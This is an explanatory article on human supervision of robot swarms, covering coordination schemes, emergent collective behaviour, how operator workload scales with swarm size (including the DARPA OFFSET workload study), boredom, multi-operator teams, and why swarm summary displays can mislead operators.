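# Human control of robot swarms: supervision, interfaces and swarm weapons

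## What a robot swarm is and what its operator does

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another towards a common goal. This lets a person, called the operator, monitor and direct the group as a whole instead of steering each robot. The idea comes from biology. Ants converge on the shortest route to food, and fish in a shoal turn together, although no single ant or fish directs the rest. Engineers hope to get similar results from cheap, simple robots for search and rescue, environmental monitoring and mapping. Armed forces want swarms for reconnaissance and attack.

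Some definitions of a robot swarm are stricter than others. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, the first survey of research on swarm operators, require that the robots coordinate through local control laws. Under these rules, each robot acts on its own state and on what it senses nearby, including its neighbours. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, require only that several robots coordinate their actions towards a goal. Neither definition specifies the number of robots. Some experts accept two robots as a swarm, while others require at least forty.

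A group of individually piloted drones meets neither definition, however large it is, because the pilots do the coordinating. Every extra drone also needs another pilot, and some drones need many more people than that. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a figure of up to 168 people to keep one Predator, a large remotely piloted military aircraft, in the air for 24 hours. The hope for swarms is that one person could run the whole group.

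A pre-programmed salvo is not a swarm either. Each drone or missile follows a route stored before launch, and if one crashes, the others carry on unchanged. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests the name "proto-swarms" for mass attacks without internal coordination. Most drone light shows probably belong with salvos. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, and an external computer commanded each of them. Spectators cannot see the difference between such a show and a swarm, because it lies in the software. A useful test is whether the robots would change what they do if one of them dropped out or their surroundings changed.

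The line between a swarm and a robot team is less clear. Kolling and colleagues exclude systems whose members hold explicit goals, plans and roles, since in a swarm the group's behaviour is not written down anywhere. A team is usually compared to a wolf pack or a basketball side, in which each member knows the plan and its own part. For that reason, the manager of CODE, a programme for cooperating unmanned aircraft run by the US military research agency DARPA, denied that it was a swarm project, though others regularly describe it as one. Verbruggen, however, lists wolf packs among her examples of swarms.

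### Four ways of organising a swarm

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) distinguishes four ways robots can coordinate. The choice among them determines much of what an operator can do later.

Under a central leader, every robot sends information to one planner, which gives each robot its own task. Air traffic control works in roughly this way, with controllers coordinating all the traffic while pilots fly the aircraft. In a swarm, the planner is itself one of the robots. If an enemy destroys it, a rule of succession can pass its role to another robot, such as the surviving one with the lowest tail number, if that robot has the equipment to lead.

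In a hierarchy, the operator sends an order to several "squad leaders", each of which directs the robots in its own squad. A large group may have further layers of leaders above the squad leaders.

Coordination by consensus has no leader. The robots exchange messages until they agree on a plan, often through a vote or an auction. For example, if an operator orders a swarm to inspect a bridge, each robot could bid based on its distance from the bridge and the sensors it carries, and the robot with the best bid would take the job.

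In emergent coordination, the robots may not send each other any messages. Each robot reacts to what nearby robots are doing, as birds in a flock do, or to marks that other robots have left in the environment, as termites do when they build mounds.

The table lists the advantages and disadvantages of each arrangement, following Scharre, Verbruggen, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. The entries are engineering judgements drawn from the literature and expert interviews, not measurements.

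| Organisation | Speed | Robustness | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central leader | Finds a workable plan quickly, but is slow to distribute orders and needs high bandwidth | Poor: loss of the leader can cripple the group unless another robot takes over | High: planners can work out the behaviour in advance |
| Hierarchy | Squads react quickly on the spot, but orders from the top take longer as the group grows | Better against broken radio links, though the leaders remain weak points | Fairly high |
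| Consensus | May need several rounds of messages to reach a good plan | Good: no single point of failure, and low bandwidth is enough | Lower: the plan forms during the mission, from local information |
| Emergent coordination | Each robot reacts at once, but the group may take many iterations to reach a good solution | Very good: works without direct communication, so jamming the radio does not stop it | Lowest: nobody can be sure of specific actions in advance |

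A central planner that sees all the data will usually find a good plan for the whole group faster, but a robot that decides for itself will dodge an obstacle faster. Which kind of speed matters more depends on how fast the surroundings change, so Scharre expected the best swarms to use a central planner while they had bandwidth and switch to local decisions when they lost it. Hierarchical control is hard to classify. Verbruggen counts it as centralised, whereas Scharre groups it with central planning when he discusses the search for a plan, and with decentralised control when he discusses reaction on the battlefield.

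Many roboticists would not call the groups in the top half of the table swarms. They consider a centrally led group an ordinary multi-robot system and use "swarm" only for decentralised groups. Military and diplomatic usage is wider, and defence contractors apply the word more loosely still. Bates and Quick (2025) criticised this loose usage in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, writing that they had found no true drone swarm anywhere. They excluded light shows, groups that follow a leader drone and a hundred drones under one operator. Bates runs a start-up that licenses the kind of software that, by this account, armies should buy, so the claim comes from an interested party. Their test also differs from the roboticists' because it requires the drones to keep a synchronised common picture of the situation, which the members of a flock do not have.

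The wider usage of "swarm" is more practical for questions of human control. Whether an operator sends a single order to fifty drones through a leader drone or broadcasts it to all fifty, the operator no longer steers the individual machines and has to find out afterwards how the group responded.

### Emergent behaviour

Each robot in a decentralised swarm follows rules about its neighbours, and no robot's program specifies the behaviour of the group. When many robots follow these rules at once, the group flocks, circles or disperses, which is called emergent behaviour. What the group is doing at a given moment is its collective state.

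A computer model of fish shoals and bird flocks, which researchers later borrowed for experiments with swarm operators, shows how little it takes. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, simulated groups of up to 100 individuals moving at constant speed in three dimensions. Around each individual lie three zones, one outside the other. The innermost is the zone of repulsion, next comes the zone of orientation, and the outermost is the zone of attraction. Ten times in each simulated second, every individual chooses a new direction:

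- If any neighbour is inside the zone of repulsion, the individual turns away from it and ignores everything else.
- Otherwise it aligns itself with the neighbours in the zone of orientation and heads towards those in the zone of attraction. If there are neighbours in both, the two tendencies count equally: d = ½(d_o + d_a), where d_o is the direction for alignment and d_a the direction for attraction.
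- If it detects nobody, it keeps its course.

The model also includes a small random error, a limit on how sharply an individual can turn and a blind region behind each individual, and none of its rules refers to the group as a whole.

Couzin and colleagues used two numbers between 0 and 1 to describe the group's behaviour. Polarisation, p = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / N, is the length of the average of all N headings, each a vector v of length 1. It is 1 if everyone faces the same way and close to 0 if the headings cancel out. Angular momentum measures how far the group rotates about its own centre. Four patterns appeared as the zone of orientation grew wider. With almost no zone of orientation, the individuals formed a loose cluster in which both numbers were low. With a narrow zone of orientation and a wide zone of attraction, they kept circling an empty middle in a torus, with low polarisation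 and high angular momentum. With a wider zone of orientation, the group travelled together while its members kept changing places. At the widest settings, it moved in a straight line in rigid formation. When the zones of orientation and attraction were both small, the group was more likely than not to break apart.

The group switched abruptly between patterns. With the radius of repulsion fixed at 1 unit and the radius of attraction at 14, the group stayed a loose cluster while the radius of orientation was close to 1. It began to circle as that radius rose towards 1.5, and it moved in a common direction once the radius passed 2.5.

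When the researchers then reversed the change and shrank the radius, the group never returned to circling. It kept travelling together until the radius fell below 1.5, then collapsed directly into the loose cluster. At a radius of 2, the same individuals with the same rules circle if the radius has been growing and travel if it has been shrinking. Couzin (2009) later stated the general principle that several stable group behaviours can exist for exactly the same individual interactions. An operator of robots built on such rules could know the whole program and every setting and still need to observe the group, or know its history, to determine its collective state.

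The animals were simulated and moved through empty space, and the dependence on history was a prediction about real shoals, not an observation of them. Robots also have to cope with wind, faulty sensors and lost messages. The model starts with rules and shows what pattern they produce. Engineers usually have the harder task of finding rules that will produce a pattern they want. They have no general method for doing this, which is one reason why swarms are hard to test.

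### Supervisory control

Under direct control, a person steers a machine with a control stick. In supervisory control, the person sets goals, monitors and occasionally intervenes while the machines steer themselves. Swarm operators have little choice but to use supervisory control, since one person can't steer a hundred machines at once. When the US Air Force began to test Perdix, a swarm of 103 microdrones released from an aircraft, a flight plan was at first requested for each drone. Because the drones work out their own paths in the air, the planners had to get used to specifying a box of airspace instead, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount.

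Supervisory control requires less continuous attention and leaves the operator freer to follow the wider situation. But Verbruggen, drawing on the engineering literature, notes that operators get bored and their attention drifts, and if an emergency forces them to take over, they first need time to work out what the system is doing.

Three phrases describe how far a person takes part in a machine's decision. A person is *in the loop* if the machine must wait for approval before it acts. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* if the machine acts and nobody can intervene. DARPA's CODE keeps a person in the loop, at least for the actions it submits for approval. The aircraft recommend an action, and the supervisor approves it, rejects it or tells them to collect more data.

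Phrases such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" mislead when applied to a whole swarm, because one swarm makes many kinds of decision. An operator may choose a target and authorise an attack, then let the swarm select which drones will carry it out, based on distance and payload. That operator is in the loop for the choice of target but out of it for the choice of drones. Nobody approves the thousands of small course changes that keep the drones from colliding. Kolling and colleagues similarly distinguish automation inside the swarm from automation of the operator's own decisions. They place human-swarm systems at 7 or above on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-point scale of automation, where 1 means the human controls everything and 10 means the machine is fully autonomous.

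Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to keep an operator even when the robots can do much on their own. First, an operator can notice and make up for shortcomings of the autonomy. In one ocean trial they describe, the robots drifted off course because of currents and sensing errors, and operators sent corrections whenever the robots surfaced and came within range. Second, an operator may have information the robots lack. For example, a rescue coordinator may have heard by telephone that a building is empty, which no sensor on the swarm can detect. Third, the goal may change partway through, for instance from searching for survivors to delivering supplies, and someone has to tell the robots.

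When the survey appeared, there was some evidence that operators improve results, but not much. In a small user study, swarms with a human operator found radiation sources significantly better than a fully autonomous swarm. A more elaborate test, with patrols and pursuits, showed only some benefit. Operators can also make the outcome worse, and Scharre warned that people would need training to recognise when an intervention does this.

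### Once round the control loop

The operator of a robot swarm, such as a group of drones searching a flooded valley for survivors, works in a cycle of observing, understanding, commanding, waiting and checking. The work can go wrong at each step.

The operator watches the drones on a display that can show only what the radio link delivers, so some positions are missing and others are several seconds old. The operator then has to work out from the dots on the map what the swarm is doing. Drones that are moving apart may be spreading out to cover more ground, as they should, or the swarm may be splitting into groups that have lost contact with one another.

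Suppose the operator decides to call the drones together. As Verbruggen points out, only the individual robots exist physically, so the order has to work through their rules, settings or surroundings, and it affects the group indirectly. The effect is also slow, because the drones must pass the order on, turn and settle into new positions. Meanwhile, the display may show what looks like disorder. If the operator loses patience and repeats the command while the swarm is only half gathered, this can split it further.

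Finally, the operator checks whether the order has worked. If the drones coordinate by consensus, the operator cannot see the exchanges that lead to a decision, and a swarm that is close to agreement can look the same as one that is stuck. An operator who misjudges this begins the next round with a mistaken view of the swarm's state and may try to correct a fault that does not exist.

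## How the operator's workload grows with the number of robots

Whether one person can run fifty robots with little more effort than five depends on how much attention each extra robot needs. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify operators' tasks by how this effort grows with the number of robots, using a notation from computer science. Programmers use it to distinguish algorithms that can handle large inputs from those that only work on small ones.

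### Three kinds of growth

Control is O(1), or "order one", if the operator's effort stays the same however many robots there are. An operator who draws a search area on a map does the same work for 10 drones as for 100, if the drones divide the area and avoid collisions by themselves.

Control is O(n) if the operator's effort grows in proportion to n, the number of robots. This happens when each robot works alone and the operator has to set its route or check each picture in which it may have found a victim.

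The operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots, written O(>n), when the operator has to manage dependencies between them. In Sycara and Lewis's example, two robots push a box. When one pushes its corner forward, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first. Timing a simultaneous attack by several aircraft is similar, because a delay to one upsets the schedule of the rest. Sycara and Lewis expected such control to be extremely difficult even with a few robots, and they concentrated their research on the other two kinds of control.

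The same swarm can move from one kind to another during a mission. Kolling and colleagues point out that when an operator divides a swarm and commands its parts separately, the effort lies somewhere between O(1) and O(n), or becomes worse than O(n). Much depends on whether the number of parts grows with the swarm. An operator who always splits the swarm in half gives two orders, whether it has 20 drones or 200. If the operator of the drones over the flooded valley instead sends ten to each village, 20 drones take 2 orders and 200 take 20, so the effort is again proportional to the number of drones. If the operator also has to keep the groups out of one another's way, there is one pair of groups to watch with 20 drones and 190 pairs with 200.

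Approving individual actions has a similar effect. Suppose each drone reports a possible survivor once every ten minutes, and the operator needs 15 seconds to check the picture. Ten drones take up 150 of the operator's every 600 seconds. Forty take up all 600, and with a hundred the operator falls another 15 minutes behind every ten minutes. A single order may still send out the whole swarm, but the checks limit its useful size to forty. Kolling and colleagues class authorising weapon releases one after another as O(n) for the same reason.

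O(1) control has a drawback too, because the operator saves effort by giving up detailed control. According to Sycara and Lewis, designers fix most of a swarm's goals and behaviours in advance, which makes the swarm hard to command beyond simple orders such as moving to a new area.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that an operator's effort stays constant as the swarm grows. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, describes an experiment in which operators either selected groups of robots or placed virtual beacons to influence those nearby. Their workload did not differ significantly between swarm sizes, though this is weaker evidence than showing that it was equal. In other experiments in the survey, manual control of the robots produced a high workload. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system that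 let a user mark regions on a tablet for a swarm to explore. Its developers tried it in a military field exercise but left its effect on the user's mental load to a later study.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can manage without loss of performance. The usual formula applies to robots that work independently, so Kolling and colleagues treat it as a special case of O(n) control.

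After the operator has attended to a robot, it works acceptably by itself for a certain period, the neglect time (NT). It then needs attention for another period, the interaction time (IT). While the first robot works alone, the operator has NT seconds for the others. Each of them takes IT seconds, so there is time for NT/IT other robots. Adding the first robot gives

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, the fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7. The operator spends the minute attending to six other robots and returns to the first just as it needs help.

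Now suppose each interaction also involves 20 seconds of waiting, perhaps because the robot's camera picture loads slowly, and the operator cannot use that time for another robot. Each interaction then occupies the operator for 30 seconds, and the fan-out falls from seven to 60/30 + 1 = 3, even though the robots are as capable as before. To get back to seven without removing the wait, engineers would have to triple the neglect time to 180 seconds.

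Swarms break several assumptions behind this calculation:

- The formula treats robots as independent and charges the operator separately for each. In a swarm, one order can reach every robot, and a fault in one can disturb its neighbours.
- It assumes that a robot does worse the longer the operator leaves it alone. Some swarms respond better to a command if the operator waits before giving it, a property called neglect benevolence.
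- It assumes that requests for help arrive one at a time. A gust of wind or a failed radio mast can put thirty drones in difficulty at once.
- It gives every robot the same neglect and interaction times, which is unrealistic when ground vehicles and drones work together.

Even for independent robots, the limit is less sharp than the formula implies. Sycara and Lewis cite human data in which performance per robot declined smoothly as the team grew, with no sudden drop at the fan-out limit. This is probably because operators can spend longer on a robot in a quiet period so that it can be left alone for longer when they are busy.

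When several robots need help at once, the way the operator chooses among them also matters. Sycara and Lewis tested this with simulated rescue robots that could report their own faults. Operators did better with these reports than without them, but they did worse when the display showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed the full list. This was odd because all the faults took equally long to repair, so the order should have made no difference.

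A second experiment used four kinds of fault with different repair times, and one version of the display put the quickest repair first. Operators with this display made fewer false identifications of victims than those who took requests in order of arrival. They also seemed to mark victims faster and recover more robots, though both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They overlooked fewer victims than operators with the full list. Software can therefore help operators use their attention somewhat more efficiently, but they still have to deal with the robots one by one.

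### One person and a hundred robots

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held six exercises at US Army urban combat training sites. At the last exercise, in November 2021, Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of the swarm operators, called swarm commanders. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

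The swarm mixed small ground vehicles with several types of drone and, on many shifts, simulated vehicles that the commander directed the same way as the real ones. On 16 November, for example, the team had 91 real vehicles ready and later added 30 simulated ones, and the commander then deployed 103 different vehicles. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked in a building with no view of the swarm. The missions included surveying buildings, finding a high-value target and securing it.

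Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues collected data from twelve shifts. Because of rain, four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks used these signals to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. Every five seconds, software combined these four estimates with a value for visual workload into one score from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload and scores of 25 or less as underload.

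Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%, though the paper gives 3.2%) indicated overload and none indicated underload. Overload did not rise steadily with swarm size, as the table shows. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, and the table leaves out three shifts in which the number of robots changed widely or is unclear.

| Shift, November 2021 | Real robots | Simulated robots | Scores in overload |
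|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 11th, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 12th, 08:30 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 18th, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The shifts also differed in commander, mission and weather, so the table cannot isolate the effect of swarm size. A comparison within one shift is more informative. On 17 November, the commander spent four minutes and fifteen seconds in overload, the longest such period in the study, while trying to give orders through a failing radio network. The swarm then had 30 simulated vehicles. Less than half an hour later, with the system working again, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks and mostly stayed within the normal range.

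The commanders' own accounts support this. Picking vehicles by hand strained them. Normally they could ask for a building to be surveyed and let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. But the software didn't distinguish between real and simulated vehicles, so on one early shift a commander who needed only simulated drones had to search the launch area for them, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander described feeling "red lined" when such work was continuous. In Sycara and Lewis's terms, losing automatic assignment had turned an O(1) task into an O(n) task.

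Outside pressure also added to the workload. On 16 November, invited visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible. The commander usually gave blocked vehicles time to find their own way out, but this time stepped in early. During the visit, 16% of the scores indicated overload, compared with less than 5% after the visitors had left.

The low overall figure combines measures that vary in reliability. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a constant for visual workload, taken from the average in a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. This value could not reflect any increase in visual workload as the display filled with vehicles. The noise meter failed for long stretches, and they replaced the missing readings with random values around the average of the good ones. But stress raised the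 commanders' heart rate, which probably made their physical workload look higher than it was. These errors bias the figure in different directions, so 3.1% is better read as a rough indication that overload was intermittent than as a precise share of the time.

The exercise also spared the commanders a good deal of work:

- The team wrote mission plans in advance, and the commander often only had to start each phase.
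- The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones went home when their batteries ran low. Other people changed the batteries, watched over safety in the field and ran the central software.
- A team member told the commander which plans and tactics to launch.
- Printed tags, which cameras can read like barcodes, stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives. Nobody had to decide from a blurred picture whether a figure was a fighter.

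Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition of real objects might increase the workload, and they expect live video to add to it. The team had tried video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because of poor picture quality, limited bandwidth and frequent loss of contact.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles in the human crew of another OFFSET team's swarm: a commander who followed the situation but gave the swarm no direct orders, an operator who turned the plan into commands, an engineer who monitored the network and the individual robots, a field operations officer, and support staff.

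The study is evidence that a specialist with a crew and a prepared plan can launch and redirect about a hundred robots without constant overload. None of its commanders were ordinary soldiers or firefighters, and it had no comparison group. In a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the work a first step towards more data and said it was not a final solution.

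### When the swarm changes size

During the OFFSET missions, the number of working robots kept changing as batteries ran down and simulated enemies disabled vehicles. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether such changes add to workload beyond the effect of swarm size itself. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones online. In each clip one drone disappeared, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

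In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones. Between clips, the swarm grew or shrank by two drones or stayed the same size. Participants generally gave the same number of drones an equal or lower workload rating if the swarm had just grown than if it had stayed the same size, and an equal or higher rating if it had just shrunk. Ten drones felt easier after eight than after twelve. Hunt and colleagues conclude that operators ease into a growing swarm and still feel some of the strain of a larger one after it shrinks. But the ratings would show the same pattern if people stayed close to the last number they had given, so the previous clip may affect the workload people feel less than it affects their ratings.

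The second study tested 18 other people with jumps of 4 to 16 drones. With jumps of eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after large increases and improved after large decreases. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that bigger jumps would move workload further from its baseline. The ratings showed the opposite, but the researchers still count the prediction as supported, arguing that a large jump shocks people into a mental reset. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful or panic-inducing. A reset is one possible explanation, but the experiment did not measure it directly.

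Designers could apply the first result by adding robots a few at a time. That advice is tentative, because software can usually watch for a missing drone, and real operators spend more of their time giving orders and dealing with unexpected problems. Hunt and colleagues also doubt that anyone can name a manageable swarm size for all purposes, since fan-out varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

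### Too little to do

Automation that keeps the operator's workload low can leave the operator with almost nothing to do. Crews of the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, already had this problem with single aircraft. MIT News reported that they spent most of their shifts, which lasted up to 12 hours, watching and waiting.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-hour simulation in which participants supervised several unmanned vehicles that scheduled their own work, sometimes imperfectly. The system needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time and became less able to stay focused on the task as the session went on.

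Some participants did well despite being distracted. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the second-best, only 1% behind, was distracted for almost a third of the session. This participant checked the system periodically and gave it just enough attention to help when needed. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Looking away may therefore be harmless if the operator returns at the right moments, which is easier when the system needs help every 20 minutes than when a fault occurs without warning.

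One remedy for boredom is an alarm that calls the operator's attention back to the task. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Cummings, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time, but may not suit those who can stay focused.

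The OFFSET study does not settle whether swarm commanders suffer from boredom, because its shifts lasted at most three and a half hours and the missions were busy. Its workload measure was also poor at detecting idleness, because it included a constant for visual workload that made up a larger share of the score when the commander did little. On the last shift, one commander had nothing to do while waiting for a colleague to start the plan, yet the scores stayed around 35, well above the underload threshold.

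Boredom becomes dangerous when the operator suddenly has to take over. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that people have to step in when the automation fails, after it has deprived them of practice. In a swarm, the workload can also jump at that moment. While the automation works, the operator can direct a hundred drones with one order. If it fails, the operator may have to find out what each drone is doing and bring it back individually, so the workload goes from O(1) to O(n) within seconds.

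Something like this happened at OFFSET on the windy afternoon of 17 November. Soon after the commander launched the mission plan, one type of drone began to fall out of the sky. Team members asked the commander to order the others home, but the display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander could not give the order until the connection was restored. The commander's workload rose during these minutes. Someone five hours into an uneventful shift might lack this commander's advantages of having helped to develop the system and being already busy with the mission.

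### Adding operators

A second operator might help when one has too much to do. Sycara and Lewis expect this to work well for O(n) tasks with independent robots, because the operators can divide the robots between them. In the example with a fan-out of seven, two operators could manage fourteen robots.

Operators who have to coordinate can each manage fewer robots. If telling a colleague about each interaction takes an extra 5 seconds, each operator can manage 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots, or ten between them. If it takes 20 seconds, each can manage three, and the pair can manage six, one fewer than one operator working alone. On these figures, adding a second operator reduces the total number of robots managed once coordination takes more than 14 seconds per interaction.

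Operators need not divide the robots among themselves in advance. In a mathematical model described by Sycara and Lewis, a robot in difficulty chooses when to ask for help and which operator to ask. The model accounts for differences in operators' skill and for the fact that delay matters more for some faults than others. For instance, a ground robot that has rolled over is useless until someone rights it, while one that keeps searching an area it has already covered may still be of some use. Sycara and Lewis found stable solutions for such a system, but these mathematical results do not show how well people would work together under it.

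O(1) tasks, in which the operator's workload does not grow with the number of robots, leave little work to divide between operators. Two people drawing search areas for the same swarm do not halve the work of drawing one, and they may give contradictory orders. If they split the swarm, each has to know where the other's part begins.

The last OFFSET shift was a small field test in which the two commanders directed the swarm together, one responsible for the west of their area and the other for the east. They could talk to each other, but neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. Afterwards, one said the arrangement had lowered the workload and spoke of trusting the colleague with the other side. The other reported a higher workload because of the extra talk in the room, the need to announce orders that might conflict, and uncertainty about whose commands had caused events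 near the boundary.

Adams and colleagues recorded workload only for the commander who felt relieved by the arrangement. The scores were all in the normal range, but this commander was not responsible for starting the mission plans and had little to do at times because the radio network failed repeatedly. The log did not record which commander issued each order. The shift shows that having two commanders can relieve one and burden the other, but a single shift under these conditions cannot show whether two are better than one.

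Operators can also divide the work by type. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the operator could ask the engineer responsible for the robots' health to investigate errors or command individual robots. This takes much of the O(n) work away from the person who directs the whole swarm, without creating a boundary on the map that drones may cross. It still requires conversation, which both commanders in the study by Adams and colleagues named as a source of workload. One found it especially tiring when a team member switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new orders.

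## Why people misread what a swarm is doing

Even an operator with plenty of time can misread a swarm and give it the wrong order. When people watch a group, they tend to explain its movements by what the members want, what they have agreed to do and who leads them. If a crowd turns into a side street, a passer-by assumes someone at the front knows a short cut. Such explanations often work for people, and they work for robot teams whose members have explicit goals and roles. But in a decentralised swarm, no robot holds a plan for the whole group, and the group's state exists only in the combined positions and movements of many machines. This creates a representation gap, because the operator thinks in terms of goals, plans and leaders while the swarm runs on local states and rules.

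A change of course is a simple example. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016), in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, approximate how the robots in a flock adjust their headings:

dθ_i/dt = k / (n_i + 1) × Σ (θ_j − θ_i)

Here θ_i is the heading of robot i, the sum runs over its n_i neighbours, and k sets how fast it turns. Each robot turns towards the average of its own heading and those of its neighbours. If the links between neighbours connect the whole group, all the robots end up on one heading. Two drones that start at 0° and 60° both settle on 30°, a course neither had before. This course results only from the averaging, so an operator who thinks the drones have noticed something in that direction is mistaken.

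Errors can look like decisions too. In an experiment reported in *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012), simulated robots misjudged the direction of every destination they were given, with a standard deviation of 60 degrees. They set off in very different directions, then averaged their headings with those of their neighbours. If thirty robots averaged independent errors perfectly, the typical remaining error would be roughly 60/√30, or 11 degrees. For four robots that had lost contact with the rest, it would be about 30 degrees, and on a map they might look like a patrol sent to investigate something.

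A robot with a wrong estimate of its own position also misinterprets the operator's command, because it takes the point that the operator clicked to be somewhere else. Nunnally and colleagues call this an intent mismatch.

### What a summary display can hide

A display could help people understand a swarm by showing a few numbers about the group instead of the individual robots, but whether this works depends on the numbers chosen. One useful number is alignment, which Couzin and colleagues measured in their simulated shoals and called polarisation. It is the length of the average heading vector.

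Average rotation, which they call angular momentum, also depends on where each robot is:

m = |r₁ × v₁ + r₂ × v₂ + … + r_N × v_N| / N

Each v is a robot's heading and each r points from the group's centre to the robot. Both are arrows of length 1. On a flat map, r × v equals r_x v_y − r_y v_x, which is 1 for a robot moving anticlockwise around the centre, −1 for one moving clockwise and 0 for one moving straight towards or away from the centre.

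Now take two groups of four robots. Their positions are the same, but some of their headings differ.

| Position | Heading in group A | r × v in group A | Heading in group B | r × v in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | −1 |

Both groups are centred at (0, 0), with every robot at distance 1 from the centre. In both, the headings add up to zero, so the alignment is 0. In group A, all four robots are circling in the same direction, so the average rotation is 4/4 = 1. In group B, two robots are moving anticlockwise and two clockwise, so the average rotation is 0/4 = 0. If the robots in group B continue straight ahead for one unit, they will collide in pairs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

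An operator who saw only the centre, the spread and the average heading could not tell the two groups apart. Showing how much the headings vary, or even listing them all, would not help, because both groups have the same four headings. The only difference is that the top and bottom robots have swapped headings. The display has to show the heading at each position or calculate the rotation.

Even a perfect snapshot leaves some doubt about what a swarm is doing. The robots in group A will keep circling only if each keeps turning left, and the group will scatter if they fly straight on. The operator has to watch for a while to find out which is happening.

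Average rotation can also mislead, because a value of 0 may mean either disorder or two streams circling in opposite directions. In simulations, Brown and colleagues tried to make a flock circle by steering the headings of some of its robots, but the steered robots often went round the intended centre in opposite directions. This kept the ring from forming and would have risked head-on collisions between real robots. Once the steering stopped, the robots settled into a single direction.

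Averages can also hide a split in the swarm. If fifty drones over the flooded valley fly north and fifty fly south at the same speed, the centre of the swarm stays over the launch point, where there may be no drone. Their headings cancel out, as they would if the swarm were circling in place. Only the growing spread indicates a split, and a normal search can produce that too.

### Do people see the swarm or the robots?

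Brown and colleagues are more hopeful about what operators can perceive. They propose that collective state is the "fundamental percept" of human-swarm interaction, meaning that people naturally see a flock or a ring without having to work it out from the individual robots. If they are right, the representation gap matters less than it seems, because an operator can recognise and use a pattern without understanding the rules that produce it.

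In their model, which resembles that of Couzin and colleagues but is two-dimensional, the robots either travel as a flock or circle in a torus. Both patterns are attractors, which means the group returns to them after small disturbances. A hundred robots can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but an operator who thinks in terms of attractors has to distinguish only two states.

Brown and colleagues then argue that if people do perceive swarms in this way, it should be possible to find rules for the robots that produce stable, recognisable patterns, to switch a swarm from one pattern to another, to identify the pattern from a few of the robots, and to adjust it, for example by turning a flock. They offer evidence for each point but acknowledge that this does not prove the original claim, since the consequences could hold for other reasons. They also call most of their evidence indirect,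 because they never measured how people perceive a swarm compared with robots moving independently.

Some of the evidence did not involve people, because software acted as the operator in the simulations of switching between patterns. A later paper, *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms*, nevertheless cites simulations by Brown as evidence that humans manage a swarm's collective state significantly better than they manage individual robots. Tests with a simulated operator can show that a method of control works, but not what a person would notice.

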